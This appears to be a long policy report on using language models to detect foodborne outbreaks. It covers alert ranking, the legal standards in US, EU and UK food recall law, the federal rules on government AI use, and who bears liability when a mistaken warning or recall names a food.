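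Some delays happen after an agency has identified a suspected product, and a faster detection system would not shorten them. In March 2026 the FDA recommended that Raw Farm, an American dairy, recall cheddar that might contain *E. coli*. The company refused for two weeks, arguing that its own tests had found no pathogens, while more customers fell ill. Food Safety News' *When risk management and consumer trust collide* (2026) describes this case and another in which ByHeart infant formula stayed on some shelves for more than two months because retailers failed to remove it.

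### What false alarms do to staff

Most false alarms never reach the public, but they take up the time of the people who check them. At a base rate of 0.3%, the model in the first table would flag 770 of every 10,000 reviews. If each flagged review took two minutes to read, staff would spend about 26 hours finding 28 true reports, not counting phone calls. Some signals require far more work than reading. For example, inspectors and laboratories investigated the 2022 complaints about a breakfast cereal and found no cause.

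A long run of false alarms can also make people worse at noticing real ones, because staff who receive too many alerts start to skim or ignore them. This problem, known as alert fatigue, is older than language models. The title of a 2019 paper by Coletta and Zhou asks what anyone can really do with 35,000 statistical alerts a week. Reading them all at two minutes each would take about 29 full-time employees.

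Raising the alert threshold can reduce false alarms, but it has its own problems. Joshi, Gormley and colleagues describe several in *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking*, based on their work at Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group, which collects and publishes American public health data. An alert that barely passes the threshold looks the same as an extreme one. When a day's alerts were dull, reviewers could not tell whether the country was healthy or the threshold was badly set. And when engineers adjusted the thresholds to match reviewers' expectations, the system tended to catch only the kinds of event that reviewers already knew about.

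### A ranked list instead of alerts

Delphi's solution was to stop issuing alerts and rank the data instead. Its system handles up to 5 million data points a day, such as county counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. It does not use a language model, so the results for text could differ.

The system works as follows:

1. An algorithm scores every data point by how far it departs from what the users have defined as normal. The scores are comparable between places and data sources, which the raw counts are not.
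2. The system lists the data streams with the most unusual ones at the top.
3. A reviewer works down the list, looking at each stream on a graph beside those of neighbouring areas.
4. The reviewer records whether there is an event, what type it is and how severe.
5. The reviewer stops when the rows no longer seem worth the time.

The last step is the main difference from an alert system. Nobody has to decide in advance how many rows deserve attention, and the reviewer can check more on a busy day than on a quiet one. This is close to an informal version of the decision rule, because each row takes a little time to check and the reviewer continues until the chance of finding something no longer justifies that time.

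Joshi and colleagues developed the system over several years, consulting five public health departments. Three reviewers, three engineers and three methodologists then met at least every two weeks for 18 months. An early version, which ran for more than 30 weeks, displayed only graphs of the top-ranked streams. In the three-month trial, the team added filters, then maps and summaries of where unusual scores were concentrated, and finally a display of how scores changed as agencies revised their data. Each stage lasted three or four weeks.

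Reviewers using the new system recorded events 54 times as fast as with Delphi's older method and five times as fast as with the early version. They recorded up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two before. They also connected more events into larger patterns, such as repeated spikes in respiratory illness across several counties in Puerto Rico. They had recorded no patterns like this with the older method and two with the early version.

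The 54-fold improvement is relative to a dashboard that reviewers searched by hand, although the abstract describes the comparison as one with "traditional alert-based methods". The team had tried threshold alerts but gave up on them because they produced tens of thousands. That is a good reason to think ranking is more practical than alerts at this scale, but the trial did not measure how much faster ranking is than alerts.

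The trial has other weaknesses. Its "national public health organization" is the researchers' own group, and only three people did the reviewing. The changes came one after another, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. The events included data errors as well as possible outbreaks, and Joshi and colleagues do not report whether the system found any outbreak sooner than another method would have. Reviewers never corrected an event they had recorded, which the researchers take as a sign of quality, but the reviewers may not have noticed their mistakes. However, the researchers registered their plans before the evaluation began and tested the system on live data in daily work, which few studies in this field have done.

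A health department could rank language model flags in the same way. It would need a score for each restaurant or product, rather than a yes or no for each review, based on how many people were ill, whether the reports were independent and how well the timing fitted. New York's pilot did a simple version of this by averaging three scores for each review. Staff could start at the top of the list as long as the scores put the likelier outbreaks first, even if they were not accurate probabilities. The department would also have to check how often signals with a given score had turned out to be real before it could decide where to stop, or compare a signal with the thresholds for an inspection or a warning.

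Outbreaks can still be missed when signals are ranked. Joshi and colleagues think reviewers missed far more events by never reaching them than by misjudging them, but the trial could not count the events they never reached. A department could estimate that number by having staff investigate a small random sample of low-ranked signals each week. Most of these checks would find nothing, so the department would have to accept some extra false alarms to learn what it was missing.

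## What must an agency show before it names a food or seeks a recall?

An agency can name a food, or ask its maker to recall it, without finding the germ in that food. To order a recall, the FDA needs a "reasonable probability" that the food is unsafe and will cause serious harm, and the legal test for a public warning is looser. In practice, officials look for several kinds of evidence that agree. A language model's flag can prompt them to look for that evidence, but it is too weak to replace it. The rules on government use of AI are strictest when a model's output is a main basis for a decision, so they may not cover a tool that shapes the decision earlier.

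### Who starts a recall

Companies carry out nearly all recalls voluntarily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Response to a Raw Dairy* (2026). Some act on their own, and others act after the FDA requests a recall. Under its regulations, the FDA can request a recall when a product on the market presents a risk of illness or injury, the company has not started a recall, and action is necessary to protect the public.

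Since 2011 the FDA has also been able to order a recall of any food it regulates except infant formula, which has a separate law. FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* sets out the steps:

1. The FDA determines that there is a reasonable probability that the food is adulterated, or lacks a required allergen label, and that it will cause serious illness or death in people or animals.
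2. It gives the company a chance to stop distribution and recall the food voluntarily.
3. If the company does not do so in time, the FDA can order it to stop distributing the food and to notify others in the supply chain.
4. The company can request an informal hearing, which must take place within two days of the order.
5. The FDA then requires a recall, changes the order or cancels it.

The FDA has used this power once, in 2018, for supplements containing contaminated kratom, a plant product.

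Legally, "adulterated" food includes both food that contains a harmful substance and food made in conditions so dirty that it may have become contaminated. The law does not define "reasonable probability" as a number or limit the kind of evidence that can be used to show it. The U.S. Code's *Mandatory recall authority* allows information gathered through a registry of industry reports or "through any other means", so the FDA could lawfully consider a language model's output. But software could not issue a recall order, because the law bars the health secretary from delegating that decision to anyone except the FDA commissioner.

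Another provision implies that the FDA can order a recall without a positive test on the food. Each year the agency must tell Congress about any ordered recall for which no test had confirmed that the food was adulterated.

A public warning requires less than a recall order. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the government publicise information about a food when, in its opinion, there is an imminent danger to health, and the company has no right to a hearing first. Companies therefore have the strongest procedural protection against recall orders, which the FDA almost never issues, even though a warning can destroy sales just as quickly. The annual report to Congress leaves out most warnings because the FDA counts only those it issues after starting the formal recall process.

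The Department of Agriculture (USDA), which regulates meat and poultry, cannot order a recall. Its Food Safety and Inspection Service can request one, issue a public health alert or detain the product.

### European and British law

The EU's General Food Law, Regulation 178/2002, also gives companies the first responsibility. A business that has reason to believe its food is unsafe must withdraw it, and must recall it from customers if other measures would not protect them.

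Article 10 requires authorities that have reasonable grounds to suspect that a food may present a health risk to take appropriate steps to inform the public and to identify the food as fully as possible. Which steps are appropriate depends on how serious and widespread the risk is. American law permits a warning but does not require one.

Under the precautionary principle in Article 7, authorities that have assessed the available information and identified a possible harm can take provisional measures while the science is still uncertain. These measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than necessary, and authorities must review them within a reasonable time. The American test for ordering a recall, by contrast, does not mention the cost to producers.

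A warning can meet the European test and still be wrong. Hamburg's officials had reasonable grounds to suspect Spanish cucumbers in 2011, but the *E. coli* found on them was not the outbreak strain.

Great Britain kept both articles in its own law after leaving the EU, and Northern Ireland still follows the EU version. British companies normally carry out recalls themselves, while the Food Standards Agency and its Scottish counterpart publish the alerts. Local officers can seize suspect food, and ministers can ban its sale in an emergency.

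### Nine patients and one brand of cheese

In the Raw Farm outbreak, the FDA named the dairy's raw cheddar on incomplete evidence, and the dairy at first refused to recall it. According to FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of E. coli O157:H7* (2026), officials knew of seven patients when the agency named the cheese on 15 March. Sequencing had found that the patients' bacteria were closely related. Officials had interviewed only three of the patients about suspected foods, and all three had eaten the cheddar. No cheese had tested positive by then.

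Three interviews can be enough to implicate a company when very few people eat its product, as with this brand of raw cheddar. Even if one person in 50 ate it, the chance that three unrelated patients all had would be 1 in 125,000. The beer that all 13 patients drank at the Illinois county fair was weaker evidence, because many healthy visitors may have drunk it too. The cheese was also a more likely source because CDC and the FDA had already identified its producer as the likely source of a similar outbreak in 2024.

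By 26 March, officials had interviewed eight of the nine known patients. All eight had consumed raw dairy products. Seven knew the brand, and all seven said it was Raw Farm. Five had eaten the company's cheddar, and two had drunk its raw milk in 2025.

The company's founder, Mark McAfee, told Food Safety Magazine that the company's own laboratory had 14,000 negative results from the period in question (*Multistate E. coli Outbreak Likely Caused by Raw Cheese*, 2026). The figure is hard to assess without knowing what the laboratory sampled. The Congressional Research Service notes that the lack of a positive test does not clear a food. If one pack in 100 were contaminated, 19 packs chosen at random would all be clean about 83% of the time.

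The FDA tested 19 samples of the cheese, and one contained *E. coli* O157:H7. But the strain was different from the one infecting these patients and was related to bacteria from another outbreak in 2025, whose patients did not report consuming Raw Farm products. The contaminated cheese had also never reached shops. The result is evidence that this germ could get into the company's cheese, but it does not link the cheese to either group of patients.

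Raw Farm began a recall on 2 April, describing it as "under protest" in a notice reproduced in the Georgia Department of Agriculture's *Product Recalls*. The company valued the affected products at about $1.5 million, far less than the 2008 tomato warning cost growers.

CDC and the FDA described their final conclusions about the outbreak differently. CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026) states that the products "may have made people sick". In a summary that Food Safety Magazine reported in July, the FDA called the company's raw cheddar and raw milk the confirmed vehicle, based on the interviews, laboratory data and a limited traceback. FDA inspectors had also found poorly maintained equipment and unsanitary handling. A model that summarised only one of these statements would misrepresent how certain the government was.

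Members of Congress asked why the FDA had not ordered a recall during the two weeks when the company refused to issue one. The FDA gave no reason, according to Food Safety Magazine (2026). Steven Mandernach, who heads the Association of Food and Drug Officials, called the decision "unusual". One possible explanation is that the interviews concerned cheese that patients had already eaten, while an order would have applied to cheese still on sale, none of which had tested positive.

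### When traceback and laboratory results fall short

Traceback mattered less for Raw Farm because patients could name the brand. It matters much more for foods such as lettuce, because buyers may not know which farm grew them. In 2011, Congress told the FDA to establish a system for tracking food through the supply chain. GAO's *Food Safety* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that FDA officials did not expect to have the system until July 2028. Earlier outbreak signals will not remove this delay.

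Laboratory evidence can also be wrong. On 1 April 2026 USDA warned the public about lead in dinosaur-shaped chicken nuggets, after a routine test in New York State. Later tests of the same lot and others found no elevated lead. USDA retracted the warning, in a notice carried on the Georgia Department of Agriculture's page, and explained that lead had contaminated the sample in the laboratory. Retesting the lot before the warning would probably have prevented the mistake, but if the first result had been right, families would have gone uninformed for longer.

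### Two complaints that led to warnings

Two recent warnings began with ordinary consumer complaints. They differ in how much the authorities had to prove.

The first case involved chicken sausages in North Carolina. Two customers told the manufacturer that they had found cheese in sausages labelled "sweet Italian". The packages may have contained a variety made with asiago, and the label did not list milk. Food Safety News' *Consumer complaints of undeclared allergens lead to USDA warning for chicken sausages* (2026) reports that USDA issued a public health alert in early December. The agency did not request a recall, because shops no longer had the product, but it was concerned that people still had some in their refrigerators.

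Two complaints were enough to seek a recall of the sausages because customers can see cheese in a sausage, and undeclared milk is dangerous to people with an allergy. USDA did not need to show that the sausages had made anyone ill. Nobody had a confirmed reaction, so this was not an outbreak. In 2022, by contrast, more than 6,000 online reports about a breakfast cereal did not establish that it had caused any illness.

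A classifier for vomiting and diarrhoea would have missed both sausage complaints. Even if someone had reacted to the milk, the protocol in the British restaurant review study would have excluded the reaction as an allergy. An agency that wants a model to read product complaints should have it flag undeclared ingredients and foreign objects as well as illness.

The second case concerned raw cat food sold under the Darwin's brand. A customer told the FDA that two cats had become ill after eating it and that one had gone to hospital. Two lots tested positive for *Salmonella*. The FDA recommended a recall, the company refused, and the agency warned the public in October, according to Food Safety News' *FDA issues another warning against Darwin's pet food* (2026). In 2025, after a consumer complaint, the FDA had also found *Salmonella* and *Listeria* in the company's dog food (FDA, 2025).

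Here the complaint led officials to test the food, and they issued a warning when they found contamination. They did not need to prove that the food had made those two cats ill, because the contaminated lots could still be in people's freezers. The warning named the lots, so it was much narrower than one about all raw pet food.

The government can also go to court. In August 2026 the Justice Department asked a judge to shut the manufacturer down. Its complaint described a four-year-old boy with kidney failure whose bacteria matched bacteria from the family's unopened pet food. That is much stronger evidence than a sick cat, and the government wanted a much more drastic remedy.

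### Using a model's flag as a reason to look

Even if a model had flagged the cat food complaint, people would still have had to do the test. Suppose a model finds 12 complaints about one brand of hummus. Staff could interview the customers, compare the number of complaints with the number for a similar brand, and ask a laboratory to test unopened tubs from the same lot. If the tests were positive, the FDA could justify a warning without mentioning the model. If the tests were negative, the agency would still have 12 complaints from people who believed the hummus had made them ill.

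Investigators must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. The model's flag is based on the complaints, so they cannot confirm it. Interviews with the customers who complained add details, but those customers have already decided what to blame. Patients who also ate the hummus but whom a laboratory identified separately would be much better confirmation.

No court seems to have ruled on whether a model's output alone could meet the American or European test. Model output alone would be a poor basis for naming a food, because most flags can be wrong when true reports are rare.

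The distinction between a reason to investigate a food and evidence against it is less clear when a model processes the evidence itself. For example, CDC's tools for reading patients' shopping receipts help produce the counts that investigators use to decide which food to suspect. An error in those counts could affect the case against a food even though the model never recommended a warning.

### What the rules on government AI require

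In the United States, the main rules for federal agencies' use of AI are in White House budget office memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It directs agencies to adopt AI faster and reserves most safeguards for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects human health and safety, among other things. Human oversight does not by itself exempt a tool.

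Before deploying a high-impact tool, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the tool, train its users and provide suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision must be able to get a human review and appeal "when appropriate". Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the tool. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

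The Information Quality Act of 2000 applies to information that federal agencies publish, whether or not they used AI. Its guidelines require agencies to review the information before release and let affected people request corrections. But the guidelines exclude press releases, and agencies can relax the standards during an urgent health threat. An outbreak warning may therefore receive less scrutiny than the report that follows it.

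CDC's *Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health* advises state and local agencies, which M-25-21 does not cover. It recommends that a person review all output and be accountable for the final product, and that agencies disclose AI use in public or significant internal documents. It describes generative AI as a drafting aid, "not an authority". Before this advice was issued, Brown County published an account of its ChatGPT use and reported that staff had checked the summaries. The advice would allow staff to enter patients' details only in an approved system with explicit authorisation.

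CDC's *AI Strategy*, for 2026 to 2030, sets goals for the agency, including trials of AI agents and controls on outside AI systems in proportion to their risk. It does not set an error rate that a tool must meet. FedScoop's *CDC releases AI strategy, guidance with eye toward ‘agentic’ uses* reports that CDC advises against using "deep research" tools, which search and summarise many sources, for tasks that need professional judgement or a comprehensive literature review.

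The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, imposes detailed duties on high-risk ones, requires transparency for some others and leaves most of the rest unregulated. Its high-risk list includes emergency patient triage and decisions about public benefits, but not outbreak detection or food recalls. The Act would probably impose few duties on the use of a model that sorts restaurant reviews. The EU has postponed the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

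One transparency rule could affect food warnings. It requires public bodies to disclose when AI wrote a text they publish to inform people about a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments, and some of the bodies they oversee, to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with people. WHO's 2021 guidance on AI for health and its later guidance on large general-purpose models recommend human control, clear responsibility and independent evaluation, but neither is binding.

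| Rule | Testing | Documentation | Human review | Reasons for those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, high-impact uses | Required before and during use | Impact assessment | Required | Appeal, but no explicit duty to explain |
| M-25-21, other uses | Not required | Entry in a public inventory | Not specified | None |
| Information Quality Act | No AI test, but quality standards | Support for published information | Review before release | Response to correction requests |
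| CDC advice to states | Output checks recommended | Disclosure recommended | Recommended for all output | None |
| CDC strategy | General goal | General goal | General goal | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Required from December 2027 | Required | Required | Explanation for people significantly affected |
| EU AI Act, most other uses | Not required | Not required | Not required | None |
| UK standard | No minimum accuracy | Public record | Must be described | None specific to a decision |
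| WHO guidance | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

### A tool classed as internal support

In its 2024 inventory of AI uses, HHS classed CDC's tool for summarising foods from receipts as "internal agency support". HHS had to say whether the tool affected people's rights, their safety, both or neither, and it answered "neither". M-25-21 has since replaced those categories. Yet in the same entry, HHS called the tool's dashboards a "decision point" for outbreak response. It also marked the Information Quality Act as not applicable, since the tool does not publish anything itself.

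There is a reasonable case for this classification, because staff can correct the extracted data and investigators would need other evidence before naming a food. But in the earlier cilantro example, a tool that missed the herb's other names would have counted three of the ten patients instead of six, and staff might have investigated a different food. People could have fallen ill because of that error, even though the tool's output would not have been the principal basis for a decision about cilantro, since nobody would have made one.

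Vought's memorandum lists ways AI can cause harm, including when it merely informs a decision, performs a background task or silently fails to act. But the memorandum requires safeguards only when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. According to a footnote, AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact area without being high-impact itself.

The memorandum also presumes that "food safety mechanisms" are high-impact, but it does not define them. It lists them beside fire safety and traffic control systems, so the phrase may refer to automatic controls in food factories, not to software for epidemiologists. The presumption applies only to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, so an agency can avoid it by concluding that its AI does not serve as one.

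HHS rarely applies the stricter "high-impact" label to its AI uses. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that only two of nearly 450 entries in the 2025 inventory had it, compared with 36% at the Justice Department and 59% at Veterans Affairs. Both HHS entries concern identity or eligibility checks, so neither is an outbreak tool. HHS presumed that another 13 were high-impact but then decided they were not. Two of those 13 extract information from free text about migrant children. HHS reasoned that they had a narrow task and that their outputs were not a principal basis for decisions. The same reasoning would apply to a tool that reads receipts.

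Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that HHS appeared to be using the phrase "a principal basis" as a workaround. FedScoop concluded that it was unclear whether HHS had misclassified anything. FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* reports that many fields are blank and the 2025 entries have no identification numbers. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check the classifications or follow one tool from year to year.

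A better test would be whether officials would still have named the food without the tool's counts. They probably would in an outbreak with strong interviews, sequencing and traceback, but they might not if receipts were the main link between patients. The inventory gives each tool a single classification, even though the answer can differ between outbreaks. HHS also marked the Information Quality Act as not applicable to the tool, but the Act's standards could still apply to a figure CDC published from it, such as a report that six of ten patients had bought cilantro.

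### The case for lighter rules

Strict rules could also lead to deaths if they delayed a useful tool. Vought argues that unnecessary bureaucracy slows the adoption of AI and that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk. CDC estimates that its internal chatbot saves more than 41,000 staff hours a year, though that figure comes from an unpublished internal analysis and mostly reflects writing and coding. Still, investigators are short of time, and a county health department may have nobody who could write an impact assessment.

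Existing methods also make mistakes, as in the 2008 tomato warning and the false alarm about chicken nuggets, yet they face no special rules. It would be odd to require months of review for software that summarises receipts when a tired employee could do the same job without anyone measuring their error rate.

The argument for light rules is strongest for tools that only suggest leads. If a model wrongly flags a restaurant, an interview or inspection can expose the mistake, and the agency loses mostly staff time. The argument is weaker for tools that count or discard evidence, because staff may never look at what the tool left out. Those tools need a measured error rate even if they do not need every safeguard for high-impact AI.

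Staff could measure the tool's miss rate by coding 300 food purchases by hand, including some under unusual names, and comparing the results with the tool's. If the tool missed 15 of them, its miss rate would be 5%, with a margin of error of roughly 2.5 percentage points. At five minutes per purchase, the work would take 25 hours. CDC could repeat the check whenever it changed the model, publish the result, and record in each investigation which counts came from the tool. A company that disputed a warning could then ask investigators to redo those counts by hand.

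## Who answers for it when a model's signal leads to a wrong warning or recall?

In the United States, a company whose food was wrongly blamed would probably bear most of the loss. American courts refused to make the federal government pay for the mistaken tomato warnings of 2008. In Germany, a court sided with a Spanish company whose cucumbers Hamburg had wrongly blamed, and the city eventually paid.

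No agency or company appears to have publicly attributed a warning or recall to a language model, so these older cases, in which people made the mistakes, are the best guide. A model may already have contributed to a warning, though. CDC has used AI to summarise patients' food purchases since 2024, and agencies have little reason to mention software when they announce a warning.

### Who controls what

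The table gives the likely position in American law, most of which courts have not yet tested on language models.

| Party | What it controls | Likely claims against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Training, and when a version changes or disappears | Breach of contract, from the vendor |
| Vendor of the tool | Prompts, alert thresholds, what staff see on screen | Breach of contract or misleading accuracy claims, from the agency |
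| Analyst | Whether to open the original complaints and approve the flag | Usually none, because the government takes a federal employee's place as defendant |
| Agency | Choice of tool, staffing, the evidence it requires, the warning's wording and timing | Negligence or taking property, with strong defences |
| Company that recalls | Scope and speed of the recall, its own tests, what it tells officials | Customers' costs if the recall was its fault, injuries if it came too late |
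| Platform that supplied the text | Which posts it keeps, filters or passes on | Breach of a data agreement, but rarely anything over what its users wrote |

A company blamed in a mistaken warning or recall has no contract with the model's developer or vendor, and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract. The EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product, but they compensate people for injury and damaged property, not companies for lost sales.

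### The tomato growers' two lawsuits

Seaside Farm, a South Carolina grower, was harvesting tomatoes while the FDA's 2008 warning was in force. It sued for $15,036,293.95, arguing that the agency had been negligent. South Carolina was on the FDA's list of places with no link to the outbreak, but news reports left out the list, and FDA officials did not mention it when they stressed how serious the outbreak was. Seaside also complained that the FDA had not tested any tomatoes before it issued the warning.

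The courts never decided whether the FDA had been negligent. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States over its employees' negligence, but it excludes "discretionary functions". Judges apply this exception in two steps:

1. They ask whether any law, regulation or policy told officials exactly what to do. If one did, the exception does not apply.
2. If officials had a choice, the judges ask whether it was the kind of choice that involves public policy. If so, the case ends there, even if the officials abused their discretion.

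In *Seaside Farm, Inc. v. United States* (2016), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the discretionary function exception applied. The law on public warnings lets the FDA judge the danger. No rule required the agency to run tests before warning the public, and its manuals mostly described what staff "may" or "should" do. Deciding when to warn also means weighing illness against harm to growers. "Acting too soon or waiting too late each entail profound potential consequences", the court wrote. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

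The exception has limits. In a case about searches of prisoners, the same court held that it would not cover conduct "marked by individual carelessness or laziness", as Rischbieter explains in *Rich v. U.S.*

Growers in Florida and Georgia argued instead that the government owed them compensation for taking their property. The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and a regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far. The growers accepted that nobody had banned them from selling tomatoes, but their crop was perishable and they had no way to contest the warnings, so they argued that the effect was the same as a ban.

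The trial court dismissed the claim because the warnings had no legal effect on the growers' property. In *Dimare Fresh, Inc. v. United States* (2015), the Federal Circuit rejected that rule, noting that government coercion can be a taking even without a formal order. The growers still lost because the FDA had only given advice and not ordered a quarantine or recall. According to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *No Regulatory Taking*, advice is not a taking even when it has a large financial effect on the market. The Supreme Court declined to hear this case too, in June 2016.

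Food Safety Magazine's *Crisis Management* concludes that companies have little recourse against an ordinary public warning. A company might have a better argument if officials had privately threatened it into a recall, since that looks more like coercion.

### Why Hamburg paid

Frunet, a Spanish organic fruit and vegetable company, sued Hamburg for about €2.3 million in November 2011 over its cucumber warning. The city replied that the warning had been necessary (Sreeraman, 2011, *Hamburg Sued For False Cucumber Warning*). In 2015 a Hamburg court ruled that Frunet should receive compensation but left the amount to be decided later, according to Food Safety News' *Spanish cucumber grower should be compensated for being wrongly accused* (2015). Hamburg's health senator announced an appeal.

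The two sides settled about six years after the outbreak. Hamburg paid Frunet and another Spanish company a mid-six-figure sum each, and Frunet bore most of the legal costs of the main case. Frunet therefore recovered perhaps a fifth of what it had claimed.

The figure is low partly because of how the court defined the loss. According to HortiDaily's *Germany to pay compensation for 2011 EHEC crisis*, Hamburg had to compensate the companies only for the extra damage caused by naming them, not for their share of the general slump in vegetable sales. A trader at Frunet said the two were very difficult to separate.

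The courts awarded nothing to growers whom officials had not named. A Berlin court dismissed two claims over the federal government's general advice about vegetables, according to Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), one of the defendants. Gleiss Lutz, the law firm that defended the government, reports in *2011 EHEC crisis* that two rocket growers dropped their appeals after the higher court indicated that they would probably lose.

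However, German officials are not always liable for naming a company. In May 2016 Bavaria's consumer protection ministry warned the public about every ham and sausage product from one manufacturer. The manufacturer's bacon had contained 190,000 *Listeria* bacteria per gram, against a limit of 100, and the bacteria matched an outbreak with more than 75 patients. On 27 May the company learned that tests had found *Listeria* in five more samples. That afternoon it asked a court to stop the warning, but the court refused, and the ministry published it that evening. The company became insolvent, and its administrator sued for about €10.7 million.

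A Munich appeal court accepted that a warning about a company's sausages was justified but held Bavaria two-thirds responsible for making it too broad. Some of the sausages were safe because the company had pasteurised them inside their packaging, and the court thought officials should have asked about this. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, overturned that ruling in *III ZR 24/23* (2024) and sent the case back. It held that food companies have a duty to cooperate, so the manufacturer should have pointed out its safe products. Officials had to investigate only if they knew, or should have known, that such products existed, and nothing in the inspection files suggested that they did.

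The German test therefore depends partly on what careful officials could have learned from their sources. If a model misread a complaint, those sources would include the complaint itself.

### Danone's claim against Fonterra

Contracts between companies often determine who pays. During Fonterra's false botulism scare in 2013, Danone recalled 67,000 cans of baby formula in New Zealand alone. It then cancelled its supply contracts with Fonterra and began arbitration in Singapore. Fonterra believed its liability was limited to $30 million, according to Food & Drink Business' *Danone awarded $163.5m in damages four years after whey protein recall*, and had listed a possible liability of only NZ$14 million in its accounts.

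In 2017 the tribunal ordered Fonterra to pay Danone NZ$183 million for its recall costs. Scoop's *Fonterra Announces Outcome of Danone Arbitration* reports that Fonterra's chief executive complained that the tribunal had not fully recognised the liability limits in the contract. The tribunal's reasoning does not appear to be public, so it is unclear why the limits failed. A software vendor with a similar clause could not be sure that the clause would protect it.

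Food Processing's *Fonterra pays NZ$183 million to Danone for recall* (2017) attributes the recall to false information from a third party. Fonterra's position was like that of a company that trusted a faulty model, but only in part, because Fonterra had also made mistakes.

### If a model misread the complaints

Suppose a federal agency uses a vendor's tool to read complaints about packaged food. The tool reports that 18 people fell ill after eating one brand of rice pudding, but 13 of them were already ill and chose the pudding because it was bland. The analyst sees the count and a short summary, and approves the flag without opening the complaints. The agency warns the public, the company recalls the pudding at a cost of $4 million, and every test comes back negative.

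In an American court, the company would probably lose a suit against the agency. A judge who followed *Seaside Farm* would treat the decision to warn, including how much evidence to gather first, as discretionary. The company could argue that misreading a complaint is carelessness, not policy, but the Fourth Circuit distinguished the prison case from Seaside's by reasoning that a contamination warning inevitably involves policy. A claim that the government had taken the company's property would probably also fail, unless officials had forced the recall.

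Depending on their contracts, supermarkets might also demand that the company cover their recall costs. The company would then pay for an error in software it had neither chosen nor seen. The agency could perhaps sue the vendor, but only for its own losses, which would be small.

A German court might decide differently, because officials could easily have read the complaints in the agency's own files. The company might still recover only part of its loss, especially if it knew something that would have cleared the pudding and did not tell officials.

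### Is "a human decided" an adequate answer?

The agency could argue that the model only made a suggestion and a person made the decision. In the rice pudding case, that is a good reason to hold the agency responsible, because the analyst could have read all 18 complaints in 36 minutes, at two minutes each.

Holding the analyst responsible would make little sense if the tool had extracted foods from 3,000 shopping receipts. Checking them at two minutes each would take 100 hours, so the analyst would be approving the results on trust. Managers who adopted the tool without measuring its error rate would then deserve more of the blame, as would a vendor that had exaggerated its accuracy. A person can't take real responsibility for an output without the authority to reject it, access to the original text and enough time to read that text.

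American courts might never examine any of this. Under the discretionary function exception, judges ask whether the kind of decision involves policy, not whether officials thought about policy when they made it, so an analyst could have the same protection whether they spent five seconds or a day on a flag before approving it.

The exception could even discourage strict rules. If a manual says that analysts "must" read the complaints, rather than "should", a claimant can cite it to argue that they had no choice. The risk is probably small, because the Fourth Circuit doubted that an informal manual could override discretion granted by law.

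There is a good argument for protecting agencies from lawsuits, since officials who feared a $15 million claim might wait for certainty while more people fell ill. The government could keep that protection and still compensate companies it had wrongly blamed, without requiring them to prove negligence. The EU's payments to vegetable growers in 2011 worked in a similar way.

### When a correct signal is ignored

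Suppose the model correctly flags six complaints about a cheese, the analyst dismisses them as another false alarm, and 40 people fall ill. The Fourth Circuit's reasoning applies to the timing of a warning, so it protects late warnings as well as premature ones.

A bus safety case from the same court supports the same conclusion. Pakalka (2016) describes *Pornomo v. United States*, a wrongful death claim against the agency that regulates bus companies. The agency had proposed an "unsatisfactory" safety rating for one company. The company failed to show that it had corrected all its violations, but the agency delayed the final rating by ten days to carry out another review. The South Carolina Law Review's *Pornomo v. United States* notes that the regulations left this extension to the agency's discretion. The court dismissed the claim.

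An analyst who considered the cheese complaints and judged them too weak would probably have the same protection. Leaving the flag unopened for three weeks looks more like carelessness. Even then, the patients would have to show that acting on the flag would have prevented their illnesses.

Because most flags may be false, it would be unfair to blame an analyst for every dismissed flag that turns out to be a real outbreak. It is fairer to ask whether the agency had a sensible method for choosing which flags to check, and whether staff followed it.

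Companies don't have the government's immunity. If a manufacturer used a model to read the complaints it received and ignored a correct flag, patients' lawyers could use the flag as evidence that the company knew of the danger. That might make some companies reluctant to use such a model.

### How soon should the FDA name companies?

In October 2026 the public learned from a federal lawsuit that an *E. coli* outbreak with about 50 patients involved chicken salad wraps from Trader Joe's, a supermarket chain. Marler (2026) objected in *Fifty people sick, a known supplier* that the FDA or USDA should have told the public this, and that the FDA was still withholding the supplier's name. USDA named the chain on 23 October. Marler (2026) argued in *USDA finally on the record; names Trader Joe's in E. coli outbreak* that doing so had no downside for the government and would have had none a month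 earlier.

The FDA has repeatedly said that federal law prevents it from releasing such information, citing the Trade Secrets Act and the exemption for confidential business information in the freedom of information law. Marler (2026), in *A company's name is not a trade secret*, replies that the FDA is treating a name as if it were a secret formula. In late October the Attorney General's office issued an opinion that the health secretary can change the disclosure rules (Beach, 2026, *Attorney General says FDA can alter regs regarding release of information*). The opinion allows more openness but does not require it. Marler is now petitioning the FDA for more openness (Marler, 2026, *Radical Transparency*).

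Marler represents patients who sue food companies, so earlier naming would also help his business. But the public health argument has merit, at least while people may still have the food at home. A name can also help patients work out what made them ill.

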